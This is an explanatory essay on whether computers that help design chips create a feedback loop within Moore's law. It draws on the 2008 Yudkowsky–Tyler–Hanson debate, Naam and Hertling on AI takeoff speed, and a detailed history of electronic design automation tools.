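# Computer-Aided Chip Design as a Feedback Loop Inside Moore's Law

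## What does it mean to say that Moore's law already contains a feedback loop?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a silicon chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described the trend in 1965, when the doubling took about a year. Two years has been the usual figure since 1975. At that rate, the count grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. The "law" describes what the chip industry has achieved, and nothing in physics requires the trend. People also use the name loosely for the falling price or rising speed of computing, which are separate trends. Computing power, for example, is often said to double every eighteen months. Several of the writers below use the name loosely, and the difference matters because better design software could make chips faster without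 adding transistors.

A new chip has to be designed and then manufactured. Designers decide what the chip should do and write its logic as code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what happens in each tick of the chip's clock. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the code into a layout, a geometrical plan for every transistor and wire, and checks the plan for mistakes. Handing the finished layout to a factory is called tape-out. The factory makes the chip by shining light through a mask onto a silicon wafer. Its methods for making transistors are its process technology, and each generation of those methods is a node. Smaller transistors are harder to print. As Fortune (2024) recounts, chipmakers struggled to work with light of short enough wavelength to draw sharp patterns until the Dutch company ASML built machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and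 no one can make today's leading chips without them.

Engineers use computers in both chip design and manufacturing: to run EDA software, simulate new manufacturing processes, and control the machines in the factory. This creates a feedback loop, because better chips make design computing cheaper, which helps engineers produce better chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes this loop from one that runs through chip production, in which robots build more factories, which make more chips. The argument about Moore's law concerns only better chips.

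### The argument in steps

The argument turns up mostly in blog posts, comment threads and interviews, and its defenders rarely spell it out. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Engineers use computers to design new chips, and those chips become the computers on which engineers design the next ones.
2. Engineers have worked this way for decades.
3. Over those decades growth stayed roughly exponential. The doubling time did not keep shrinking, as one might expect if every generation sped up the next.
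4. So a trend line through the past already includes whatever the loop contributes.
5. An AI system that designs chips is a better design tool, and the industry has been getting better design tools all along.
6. So better design tools alone give no reason to expect the line to bend upward.

Given the history, the claim that the trend line includes the feedback loop is true almost by definition, because the recorded rise in transistor count includes the effect of everything that contributed to it, better design tools among them. The claim that AI is one more design tool is much more open to dispute, and most of the disagreement is ultimately about that claim.

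Extending the trend line also assumes that design tools will keep improving at their past rate. If they began to improve much faster, the trend would not be a basis for predicting the result, even if the new tools were of the same kind as the old ones. So the argument works against the claim that "computers will soon help to design computers, therefore growth will accelerate", but it is much weaker against the claim that they will soon help a great deal more.

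In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied similar reasoning to economic growth rather than transistors. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he sees AI "as an extension of computing", and asked what anyone would have put on the vertical axis to chart computing's progress since the 1970s. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a critical write-up of the interview, paraphrases him as believing that an intelligence explosion has been going on for decades and that AI continues it.

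### Tyler and Yudkowsky, December 2008

The best-known exchange on the question took place in December 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson were arguing about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, thought both men had missed something that was already under way.

Tim Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that people and machines together already form a system that improves itself. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without sophisticated machinery. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing still better machines, but Tyler replies that no such machine is necessary. He says machines take over the human share of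 the work gradually, one domain at a time. He does not expect a sudden speed-up even when people finally drop out, since machines will by then be writing most of the code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), boiled this down to the claim that chip engineers use computers now, so Moore's law is already recursive, and he cheerfully called Tyler his strawman. (Tyler answered in the comments that he had not said quite that, but would happily defend something like it.) To explain what he thought was missing, Yudkowsky told a story about a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. The friend believes he has discovered compound interest. In fact his total earnings still climb in a straight line, at $100,500 a year where they used to climb at $100,000. Compounding starts only when he puts the payments back into more bonds, over and over. If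 he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of what they pay, then his holding *y* follows

dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y = 0.04y,

which is exponential growth at about 4% a year. And if he reinvests only a tenth of a percent of his earnings, he does have a genuine loop, but such a weak one that its effects would take a very long time to show.

One can find out which case the friend is in by giving him a $10,000 windfall and watching whether his later earnings rise. Yudkowsky proposed a similar thought experiment about Intel. He asked how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers could use only computers like those available in 1998. He also asked how much sooner it would arrive if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the computing power but none of the knowledge that went into it.

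He guessed that the doubling time, then eighteen months, would be nineteen months with old computers and seventeen with computers from the future, "something like that". He did not expect old computers to return the industry to its 1998 pace, or future ones to cut the doubling time to 1.8 months. Computing power did not seem to him to be the scarce resource, since Intel presumably spent far less on it than on salaries and factories. He added that he did not work at Intel and could not answer his own questions.

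Yudkowsky's guess implies a weak feedback loop. Computing power grows about a hundredfold in ten years if it doubles every eighteen months, so on his numbers, computers a hundred times better would make the industry's pace about 6% faster. If the doubling time fell to seventeen months and stayed there, chips would improve about 133-fold in a decade instead of about 102-fold, but nobody looking at the curve would notice when the change began.

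The commenter GenericThinker objected that modern processors were too complex to design without modern computers. Engineers have to simulate a chip before they make it, to catch errors in its logic and confirm its performance, and in his view simulating Intel's newest experimental chip on 1998 hardware would be impossible. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would connect many old machines, and he expected the cost to remain a tiny part of its income. He allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. GenericThinker later softened "impossible" to extremely difficult and very expensive. Their positions were then closer than their tone suggests, since both were arguing about the cost, though neither had figures for it.

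Yudkowsky's test is about the effect of more or less computing, so the objection that chip design is impossible without computers does not settle it. Computers may be indispensable, yet adding more may help little once engineers have plenty, just as a restaurant needs water but would not serve twice as many dinners if its water supply doubled. A commenter named Jed, who had worked at Intel, did address the effect of more computing. He put it well above Yudkowsky's guess for chip design, though he had no firm opinion on manufacturing processes. Yudkowsky replied that he had had no idea Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations.

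In his own reply, Tyler agreed that swapping the computers at Intel would change little, but said this was "the wrong sum". Intel's chips also go to the people who write the software tools that Intel uses, to the companies that make its monitors and other equipment, and to everyone who puts something useful on the internet. Intel is one part of a much larger self-improving system, so an experiment on Intel alone leaves most of the loop untouched.

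This seems right as a criticism of the test, but it also weakens Tyler's argument. If the loop runs through the whole of civilisation, nobody can confidently predict, even in a thought experiment, what would happen if the computers changed and everything else stayed fixed. Tyler's positive evidence was that we would not see steady technological progress without self-improvement. But steady progress could also come from an industry that hires more researchers and spends more money every year, and another commenter in the thread wondered how much of Moore's law came from that.

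### Naam and Hertling, 2014

Ramez Naam, a science fiction novelist who also taught at Singularity University, brought the argument to a wider audience in 2014 in two guest posts on novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He argued against the idea of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI could design a better AI, which would design a still better one in less time, until machines surpassed human intelligence within days or minutes.

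Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, offers Intel as a counterexample. He describes the company as an entity with far more than human intelligence, made up of tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores, that designs better processors and better software for designing processors. This loop has helped drive Moore's law, which Naam finds impressive, but the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. Ed Felten later argued similarly, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), that people who believe in a singularity have to explain why it hasn't happened already.

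Tyler and Naam hardly differ about the curve itself, and both start from the fact that people and computers are building better computers. Tyler concludes that the intelligence explosion has begun, while Naam concludes that this kind of loop does not explode.

Naam backs the example with some arithmetic. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of the intelligence one is aiming for. In the version on his own site, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself; the next step gains 19%, and the steps after that less and less. The gains are successive square roots of 2, and multiplied together they come to

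2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2,

so the AI doubles its intelligence once, in total, and stops. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, quotes the original wording, which was harsher. As Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reproduces it, the new AI would be only 70% as intelligent as its maker. In the follow-up post Naam published curves that a reader, Paul Baumbart, had calculated for various degrees of difficulty. Almost any difficulty steeper than linear led to levelling off. The curves counted hardware that the AI designs for itself, but left out improvements in hardware that arrive from elsewhere.

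Naam's arithmetic is hard to reconcile with his Intel example. If each turn of the loop gains less than the one before, Intel's progress should have slowed to a stop, yet Naam himself says it kept a constant pace. Something must have offset the shrinking gains, and the obvious candidates are the extra people and money that the industry took on as it grew. Gwern objects that Naam assumes fixed resources, especially in the follow-up, and Intel's were far from fixed. Intel's history is therefore decent evidence that a loop of people and computers can run for a long time without a takeoff, but poor evidence for Naam's particular mathematics.

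William Hertling, another novelist, wrote what he called a slight rebuttal, but he agrees with Naam about the hard takeoff and adds another reason. Suppose an early AI tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checking that nothing else got worse. One round of improvement then takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years. Running the trials in parallel won't help much if a single copy of the AI already needs 10,000 computers.

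Hertling disagrees with Naam about what follows once an AI of roughly human ability exists, though he does not dispute the Intel passage. He uses Moore's law loosely to mean that computing power doubles every eighteen months, and calculates that an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Chess followed this pattern, and millions of machines can now run a program stronger than any of the perhaps few thousand very strong human players. Hertling therefore expects a "soft takeoff", in which a population of fast AIs appears within about twenty years of the first one. He also thinks Naam underrates the incentives to build such systems and the risks they pose.

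This reply doesn't refute any step of the argument about Moore's law, since the hardware trend continues unchanged in Hertling's scenario. But it does show that the conclusion rules out little. Even if chips keep improving at the same rate, what people do with them can still change very quickly.

### A loop can exist and be weak

Much of the confusion in these debates comes from conflating the claim that the loop exists with the claim that it is strong. Its existence is easy to accept. Robin Hanson, in *Fund UberTool?* (2008), points out that tools of all sorts form such cycles, in which one type of tool helps people improve another, which helps with a third, and so on back to the first. These cycles contribute to ordinary growth. Tools improve together especially fast only when the cycle is short and the help at each step is strong, and Hanson adds that such spells usually end quickly. In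 the thread under Yudkowsky's post, he also complained that "recursive" could mean either a circle of things that encourage one another's growth or growth that accelerates, and that the first need not involve the second. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives him some support by finding that runaway growth is harder to get from a feedback loop than recent economic models suggested.

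In the comments, Yudkowsky eventually put the question more clearly. He asked whether giving Intel much more or much less computing power would change its progress enormously or only by a small fraction. If the change would be enormous, then the computers that Moore's law produces keep the research on schedule, and the loop could plausibly explain why the curve is exponential. If the change would be small, the explanation must lie elsewhere. He suggested that perhaps Intel simply spends just enough to reach the next multiple of performance that its market will pay for. A commenter objected that he had not said where "fractional" ends and "tremendous" begins. That is fair, but Jed's estimate and Yudkowsky's were far enough apart for the distinction to be useful without an exact border.

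The steady history of Moore's law is reassuring about AI only if the loop was strong. If cheaper design computing was a large part of what made each generation of chips possible, then decades of steady doubling are real evidence that a strong loop can run without a runaway, and anyone who expects AI to bend the curve has to explain why. If the loop was as weak as Yudkowsky guessed, the trend line still includes its effect, as the argument claims, but that effect is tiny. The steady curve is then no guide to what a strong loop would do, for instance in Yudkowsky's imagined case of engineers who themselves run on the chips they design. Yudkowsky was not reassured by Moore's law, but his position depends on the loop having been weak.

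A strong loop held back by rising difficulty could produce the same steady doubling as a weak loop in an industry that keeps adding engineers, so the curve alone doesn't show which view is right. Telling them apart requires knowing how much of the work of improving chips is computing, and how much faster that work goes when computers get better.

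## What have computers done in chip design since the 1970s?

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, point out that Gordon Moore's 1965 paper raised the possibility that the labour of designing such complex chips would hold back the growth he predicted. By 1979 this was a practical concern. Lattin (1979), in *VLSI Design Methodology*, estimated that a chip with 100,000 transistors would take at least 60 person-years to design with the methods Intel was then using. He warned that without a major change in method, designers would leave much of what factories could print on a chip unused.

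Intel could not keep up with the exponential growth in chip complexity by hiring alone, because it would have needed exponentially more engineers. Instead, its engineers wrote or borrowed new software for each generation of processor to help with whichever task had become most burdensome. They started with the layout and worked up towards the logic, so they often automated the first steps in designing a chip last.

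### Describing the chip and running the description

A processor design starts with a specification of which instructions the chip must carry out and how fast. In the 1970s, Intel's engineers worked from the specification to draw individual transistors in pencil, and looked for logical mistakes mostly by hand. In the middle of the decade, Intel wrote a program called LOCIS that simulated standard logic gates (small circuits that compute AND, OR and the like), and the designers of the 8086 processor translated their drawings for it. The attempt failed because the chip was full of clever transistor arrangements that matched no standard gate, and because the program produced too many irrelevant timing warnings.

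In 1978 engineers worked backwards from the drawings of the 8087 arithmetic chip to write a FORTRAN program that behaved like it. For the 80286, which came out in 1982, they wrote RTL code first, ran it to see whether the logic worked, and then translated it into circuits by hand. A second simulator ran the circuits, and the engineers compared each signal in the two simulations at every clock tick.

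RTL simulation relies on every part of the chip waiting for a common clock that is slow enough for all signals to settle between ticks. The simulator can then compute only the settled values and ignore everything in between. IBM's engineers designed their 3081 mainframe under the same restriction. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that it made simulation ten to a hundred times faster than the older method of tracking every change in every signal. This speedup came from restricting how circuits were designed rather than from using faster computers.

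The computing needed to simulate one tick grows roughly in proportion to the number of gates, but the number of ticks worth simulating grows much faster. Every extra bit of storage doubles the number of states the chip can be in, so engineers can test only a sample. On an IBM workstation of the 1990s, a model of the PowerPC 601, with about a million transistors, ran at 350 ticks per second. The real chip ran at around 66 million, so simulating one second of its operation would have taken more than two days. A model of eight Power3 processors, with a total of 128 million transistors, ran at ten ticks per second. IBM partly made up for the slow speed by running separate tests on hundreds or thousands of workstations, which together could simulate a billion ticks in a weekend.

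It also built computers solely to simulate other computers. One of these, the Engineering Verification Engine, ran models of multiprocessor systems at 250 to 1,000 ticks per second, compared with half a tick per second for software on a mainframe. A later machine reached between 50,000 and a million ticks per second, which is fast enough for emulation, in which engineers can run real programs on hardware that stands in for the unfinished chip.

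Simulating new chips on existing computers is the most direct form of the feedback loop, and it created real demand for computing. According to Gelsinger and colleagues, the 386 was the first project on which RTL simulation made up the largest part of the team's computing. The benefits are harder to measure. Simulation caught 84% of the logic errors in IBM's 3081 before anyone built the hardware, and by 2000 IBM's standard was above 96%. The share of errors missed therefore fell by about a factor of four, even though the designs were far more complicated. Both better test programs and more computing contributed to that improvement.

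### Proof, and the Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that his Pentium computer was getting some divisions wrong. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 should begin 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip used a lookup table to divide, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers would go wrong. A simulator running a few hundred ticks per second would have needed well over a decade to find one such error. Intel eventually set aside $475 million, largely to replace the chips.

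Testing checks a circuit on a sample of inputs, whereas a formal proof covers all of them. Comparing two circuits' outputs for every combination of inputs would prove that they compute the same function, but 64 inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations. In 1986 Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University showed how to shrink the comparison with binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram can be pictured as a tree of questions, one for each input in a fixed order, with the circuit's output at the end of each branch. Identical parts of the tree are merged, and any question whose two answers lead to the same place is removed. For a given order of questions, each function has exactly one such diagram, so two circuits are equivalent exactly when their diagrams match. A circuit that reports whether an odd number of its 64 inputs are on needs a diagram with only 127 questions.

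Not every function shrinks like this. The diagrams for multiplication and division grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the questions. But engineers can still apply the method to one step of the calculation at a time, and in 1996 Bryant showed that Intel could have found the bad table entries this way. By 1999 Intel engineers had published a formal verification of the floating-point unit in another Intel processor, the Pentium Pro.

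Companies had started using proof before the Pentium's troubles. From 1982 IBM used a program that proved a mainframe's gates equivalent to its high-level description, so engineers didn't have to simulate the gates. In the early 1990s IBM added model checking, which checks whether any state a circuit can reach breaks a stated rule, such as "two units never control the bus at once". Because the number of states grows so quickly with the size of the circuit, engineers used model checking on pieces such as cache controllers and simulated whole processors.

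Satisfiability solvers later took over much of this work. To compare two circuits, an engineer writes a logical formula that is true only when their outputs differ, and the solver searches for inputs that make it true. It guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it backs up and records the guesses responsible so that it never tries that combination again. If the solver rules out every possibility, the circuits are equivalent. The worst case still takes exponential time, but solvers built on this idea in the late 1990s and early 2000s could handle many practical formulas that were too large for decision diagrams. A better algorithm could matter more for this problem than a decade of faster chips, because when running time grows exponentially, doubling a computer's speed only slightly increases the size of the formulas it can solve.

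### Turning code into gates

People still translated RTL into gates by hand for the 80286. Logic synthesis automates that translation. IBM's early synthesis programs looked for the smallest possible arrangement of gates within a restricted form, and their running time could grow exponentially. In 1979 an IBM team started again with the idea that the result did not have to be optimal. Human designers' logic wasn't optimal either, and a program only had to meet the same requirements for speed, area and testability.

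Their system made many small local changes. For example, it could replace (a AND b) OR (a AND c), which takes three gates, with a AND (b OR c), which takes two and always gives the same answer. After simplifying the logic, it replaced the abstract gates with cells from a library of ready-made circuits, then reworked any path that was too slow. Each local change involves only a handful of neighbouring gates, so one pass over the chip takes time roughly proportional to the chip's size. Meeting a tight speed target can take many passes, however. IBM first used the system on production mainframe chips in 1982.

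Albert Yu, who managed Intel's microprocessor division, wanted a new processor every two years and thought that only new tools would make that pace possible. Intel began with the 386, automating the design of its control logic with researchers from the University of California, Berkeley. Engineers still designed the datapath (the part that does arithmetic and moves data) and a few other blocks themselves, because their skill made more difference there. The 486, which came out in 1989, had more than four times as many transistors and reused much less of the earlier design. Intel considered using more people, but doubted that it could find, train or manage a team much larger than the hundred or so who eventually designed the chip. So it aimed for automatic translation all the way from RTL to layout. In the same years, the new company Synopsys began selling logic synthesis software to other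 chip designers.

Designers of Intel's older chips had achieved high density by adjusting the size of each transistor individually. The 386 instead used CMOS, a type of circuit that gained much less from such adjustments, so building it from standard cells sacrificed less density.

### Checking voltages and delays

Logic gates are a simplified model of transistors, whose voltages take time to change. Before the 1970s, engineers often checked a circuit by building a prototype on a bench. SPICE, a program Berkeley released in 1973, let them calculate the voltages. They could use "computers to build better computers", in a phrase from nanoHUB, an online resource for nanotechnology.

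SPICE treats a circuit as a network of junctions, and uses the fact that the currents flowing into and out of each junction must balance. It moves forward through time in small steps. Take a capacitor *C* (a store of charge) that drains through a resistor *R*. Its voltage *v* obeys dv/dt = −v/RC, and for a step of length *h* the program can replace the rate of change with a difference:

(v_new − v_old)/h = −v_new/RC, so v_new = v_old/(1 + h/RC).

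With *h* equal to a tenth of *RC*, one volt falls to 0.909 after one step and 0.826 after two. The exact values are 0.905 and 0.819. Smaller steps are more accurate but take longer. The right-hand side uses the new voltage instead of the old one, which keeps the calculation stable if the steps are large. A real circuit has one such equation for each junction, the equations are linked, and a transistor's current does not rise in a straight line with its voltage. So at every step the program starts with estimated voltages, approximates the transistors' current-voltage curves with straight lines, solves the resulting equations and repeats until the answer stops changing.

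Most junctions in a circuit connect to only a few others, so most of the coefficients in the circuit's equations are zero. SPICE skips these zeros, so its solving time grows only somewhat faster than the number of junctions. If every junction directly affected every other, the time would grow with the cube of that number. Memory was still a severe limit. Nagel (2004) recalls in *The Life of SPICE* that Berkeley's mainframe gave him 256 kilobytes by day and 384 at night, enough for about 25 transistors. By 2004 SPICE programs could handle circuits a thousand times larger, but chips had grown to tens of millions of transistors.

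Engineers therefore use SPICE on small circuits, such as the cells in a library, and a cruder method, static timing analysis, on the whole chip. It adds up the delays of the gates and wires along the paths a signal can take between one clock tick and the next. A gate's output is ready one gate delay after its last input arrives, so the program needs to visit each gate only once if it first visits the gates that feed it. Checking every path separately could take exponential time. IBM developed the method for the 3081, while Intel's engineers found most of the slow paths on the 80286 only after the chip had been made. They slowed the clock until everything worked, then sped it up again and lengthened one pulse at a time to see which operation was late. Intel adopted timing analysis after rival manufacturers of the same processor found ways to make their versions faster.

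### Rules for drawing the chip

In the 1950s, IBM's engineers made masks by hand with coloured plastic sheets and tape. Computers gradually replaced the knife and the drawing table. By the 1970s Intel's draftsmen kept their layouts on dedicated computer systems, because the drawings had become too complicated to maintain on paper.

Every layout has to obey the factory's design rules, which set minimum sizes for wires and the gaps between them. Lynn Conway, in *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, says these rules often ran to 40 pages and were different for every manufacturing process. In 1977, at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, she worked out how to fit them on two pages by expressing them as multiples of a single length, λ, that depends on how finely a process can print. A wire in the metal layer, for instance, has to be at least 3λ wide, which is six micrometres if λ is two micrometres.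 When a better process halves λ, the same drawing is still valid at half the size.

The simplified rules wasted some space, because each had to be generous enough to work with any process. Conway thought this was worthwhile because density was doubling every two years, so a designer would do better to finish quickly and move to the next process than to spend months making the layout smaller. The textbook she wrote with Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology, *Introduction to VLSI systems* (1980), taught the method to people who had never worked in a chip factory. The simple boundary between design and manufacture let them design a chip without knowing all the peculiarities of the factory that would make it.

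Little of this required more computing. It even reduced the computing needed, because a program can check rectangles on a regular grid more easily than shapes at arbitrary angles. The check compares each shape with its neighbours, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of shapes. Crediting all the progress in design since 1970 to cheaper computers would therefore overstate the strength of the feedback loop.

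### Placement by simulated annealing

Once the gates exist, the next step is to decide where they go on the chip. Placing connected parts close together keeps the wires short, which makes the chip faster, but crowding too many into one region leaves no room for the wires. IBM had used software for placement since the mid-1960s. Its early programs swapped parts to improve one thing at a time, such as wire length or congestion.

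Swapping parts and keeping only the improvements usually leads to a dead end, an arrangement that no single swap can improve although much better ones exist. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, borrowed a way out from physics. A metal that cools slowly settles into a more orderly structure than one that cools suddenly, because its atoms have time to move out of bad positions. Their method gives every arrangement a cost, which might combine wire length and congestion, and tries random swaps. It keeps every swap that lowers the cost. A swap that raises the cost by Δcost is kept with probability

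exp(−Δcost/T),

where *T* is an artificial temperature that the program gradually lowers. Suppose a swap adds 10 units to the cost. At a temperature of 20 the program accepts it with probability exp(−0.5), or about 61% of the time. At a temperature of 5 the figure is 14%, and at 1 it is about one in 22,000. The program therefore wanders freely at first, settles the broad arrangement while it is fairly hot, and sorts out the details as it cools.

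In one test, the researchers divided about 5,000 gates between two chips, trying to minimize external connections. A random division needed about 3,000 connections on each chip. Accepting only changes that improved the division reduced that to about 700, and annealing reduced it to 353 on one chip and 321 on the other.

They also rearranged 98 finished chips on a module of the IBM 3081, which had room for 100. There are about 5 × 10^157 possible arrangements, too many to check. The program tried 250,000 swaps in twelve minutes on an IBM mainframe. It found an arrangement with about 10% less wire than the original, by the researchers' estimate, and with peaks of congestion about 30% lower. People had designed the original arrangement in groups of chips, each usually placed by one designer. The saving in wire was useful but modest, and it came from one module. The method's bigger attraction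 was that it could minimize any quantity that could be calculated, so IBM could combine all its constraints in a single measure. By its own account, IBM was using annealing in production by 1981, two years before the paper appeared.

Intel placed cells on the 386 with TimberWolf, an annealing program from Berkeley. It ran on an IBM 3081, the same model whose chips the IBM researchers had rearranged. Gelsinger and colleagues recall having plenty of computing time, so they could keep adjusting the program's settings to get better layouts. By contrast, *Using CAD Tools in the Design of CRISP* lists total compute time among the practical problems Bell Labs engineers had in designing CRISP, a processor with 172,163 transistors. Extra computing would probably have helped some designers much more than others, so it is risky to judge the industry from Intel alone.

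The number of swaps has to grow at least in proportion to the number of parts, and a good result usually requires slower cooling too. By 2000, some of IBM's placement problems had more than two million parts, and the company was combining annealing with faster methods. One method divides the chip into regions and assigns parts to them so that few wires cross the boundaries. Another treats the wires somewhat like springs and solves for the positions that balance their pull. Annealing remained in use, and much later researchers compared reinforcement learning with it and other methods.

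The last step before making the masks is wiring, or routing. A basic router searches outwards from one end of a connection until it reaches the other, treating existing wires as obstacles. If a connection is blocked, the program removes some wires and tries again. IBM's automatic routers, used on more than 700 chip designs in the 1970s and 1980s, were not guaranteed to complete every connection, so the company also gave its engineers an interactive program for finishing the rest by hand.

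### The factory's own computing

The methods described so far help a team use the transistors it has, but they don't make transistors smaller. Moore's law in the strict sense is about the number of transistors on a chip. That number grows if transistors shrink or if the factory can make larger chips that work. Both depend mainly on manufacturing, which computers help with in other ways.

Computers have simulated manufacturing steps and transistors, which engineers call technology computer-aided design (TCAD). Without it, engineers have to test a new recipe by processing actual wafers, which takes weeks, and measuring the results. A process simulator predicts how far added atoms spread through the silicon when the wafer is heated, and how a layer of oxide grows. Stanford University released an early and widely used one, SUPREM, in 1977. A device simulator then takes the predicted structure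 and calculates how current flows through it. It divides the transistor into a fine grid and solves equations for the electric field and the movement of charge at each point.

The computation such a simulation needs depends on the grid and the physics, not on how many transistors the finished chip will have. A square grid with 100 points on each side has 10,000 points, while a cubic grid has a million. As transistors shrank, the computation per simulation rose because engineers had to simulate them in three dimensions more often and include effects they could previously ignore.

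The other big use of computing is correcting the masks. Light spreads slightly as it passes through small openings, which blurs the pattern printed on the wafer, rounding corners and shortening lines. This mattered little when the shapes were much larger than the wavelength of the light. Until the early 1990s, IBM's software for preparing mask data mainly cut complicated shapes into simpler ones that the mask-making machines could draw. In 1993 the company introduced a system that included optical proximity correction, which distorts the mask so that the shape prints correctly. In its more elaborate form, the software divides the edge of every shape into short segments, simulates the image the mask would print, moves each segment slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. This work grows at least in proportion to the number of shapes on the chip, and each new node tends to need it on more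 layers and in finer detail.

The design tools probably supported Moore's law indirectly. Lattin feared that designers would leave the factories' best technology "grossly under-utilized", which would have meant fewer customers to pay for the next generation. Sangiovanni Vincentelli and Sciuto, in *Looking into the crystal ball*, reproduce estimates that a factory for the 32- and 28-nanometre nodes cost $3 billion, developing the process another $1.2 billion, and designing a chip $50 million to $90 million. Spending on that scale only makes sense if many teams can design something to manufacture. The figures also show that a lot of the money went into buildings, equipment and process research, but they don't show how much of any item was computing.

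Design and manufacture aren't entirely separate, either. IBM's engineers found that arranging wires so that specks of dirt and other defects did less damage could raise the share of working chips by as much as 20%. The same factory can then produce more working chips without shrinking anything on them.

### "Artificial intelligence" in the 1980s

People were applying what they called AI to chips more than forty years ago. The most ambitious attempt was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford that searched for new ideas using rules of thumb and could invent new rules. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (1982), Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied it to three-dimensional chips, which have stacked layers of transistors. Hardly anyone knew how to design such chips, so the programmers had no experts whose knowledge they could copy.

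Eurisko proposed a device, determined its function, checked whether it already recognised that function, and evaluated the result. In the first experiment it quickly rediscovered several well-known components, including the ordinary transistor. The researchers were not impressed, because those devices had very short descriptions in the language they had given it. They then represented devices as arrangements of small cubes, and Eurisko searched these arrangements exhaustively. It found little of value, although a week-long run produced a compact circuit for storing one bit.

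The third experiment used rules of thumb to guide the search. Almost immediately, a rule that favoured symmetry led to a small device that computed two logical functions at once, and Gibbons made working examples in his laboratory in April 1982. The AI program had produced novel hardware, but it was a single device in a technology that makers of ordinary processors did not adopt, and nothing in the article suggests that it sped up commercial chip design.

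Expert systems, which applied if-then rules that programmers had collected from human specialists, were more common. *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD* (Stefik and de Kleer, April 1983) reported that the computer maker DEC used one called XCON to configure every VAX computer it shipped. XCON worked out which existing components an order needed and how they fitted together, but it did not design chips. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon applied expert systems to processor design with the Design Automation Assistant, which used rules from interviews with designers to turn a description of what a processor should do into a plan of its registers and connections.

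Some of this work became part of ordinary design software. In the mid-1980s, a group at General Electric built SOCRATES, a logic synthesis program that included an expert system with rules for improving a circuit. Members of the group, including Aart de Geus, left in 1986 to found Synopsys, and customers came to know the company's product as logic synthesis.

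## How can a feedback loop run for decades and leave growth exponential?

A feedback loop can run for decades and leave growth exponential if computers improve at about the same pace as the problems engineers use them for get harder. *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong by a user called rwallace, applies this idea to chips. Each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, but each generation also takes twice as much computing power to design in a given time. Engineers with machines twice as fast therefore still need two years to design the next chip. Speed keeps doubling every two years, which is exponential growth.

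Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) stresses that this differs from hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. He notes that most writers on an intelligence explosion mean hyperbolic growth. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. To speed up Moore's law, the loop would have to raise the percentage rate, which rwallace's engineers never manage to do.

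This answer requires design difficulty to grow exactly as fast as computing power. If each generation took only 1.9 times as much computing to design as the one before, each design would take 5% less time. Two-year generations would shrink to about nine months after twenty generations, and infinitely many would fit into forty years. With 2.1 times as much computing per generation, the twentieth would take more than five years. Such a precise match over half a century would be a strange coincidence, so something else probably helped keep growth exponential.

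### Returns that shrink faster

Ed Felten, on the Princeton CITP blog, suspects that extra computing helps less than rwallace's rule implies. He uses the example of chess, where Elo points measure players' strength and a player rated 100 points above another can expect to score about 64% against them. The ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while their hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines is similar. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its quality, its quality after a time *T* grows roughly like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line.

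With logarithms to base 2, for instance, a machine of quality 2 improves at a rate of 1 and a machine of quality 1,024 at a rate of 10. For growth to be exponential, the second machine would have to improve at a rate of 512. If chip design worked like this and the loop were its only driver, growth would have fallen behind Moore's law long ago.

Chess may be a misleading comparison, because transistors can be counted directly, while chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Every 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. A program that gains points steadily is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially, so its progress is linear if measured in points and exponential if measured in odds.

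The same ambiguity came up in the comments on *The Curve of Capability*. A reader asked whether each doubling of resources was supposed to add a fixed amount of capability or a fixed percentage. The post's chess example suggests a fixed amount, but rwallace replied that he meant a percentage, and gave chip design as perhaps the clearest case, since doublings of input there keep producing doublings of output. The difference matters because a feedback loop can sustain exponential growth with percentage returns but not with Felten's logarithmic returns.

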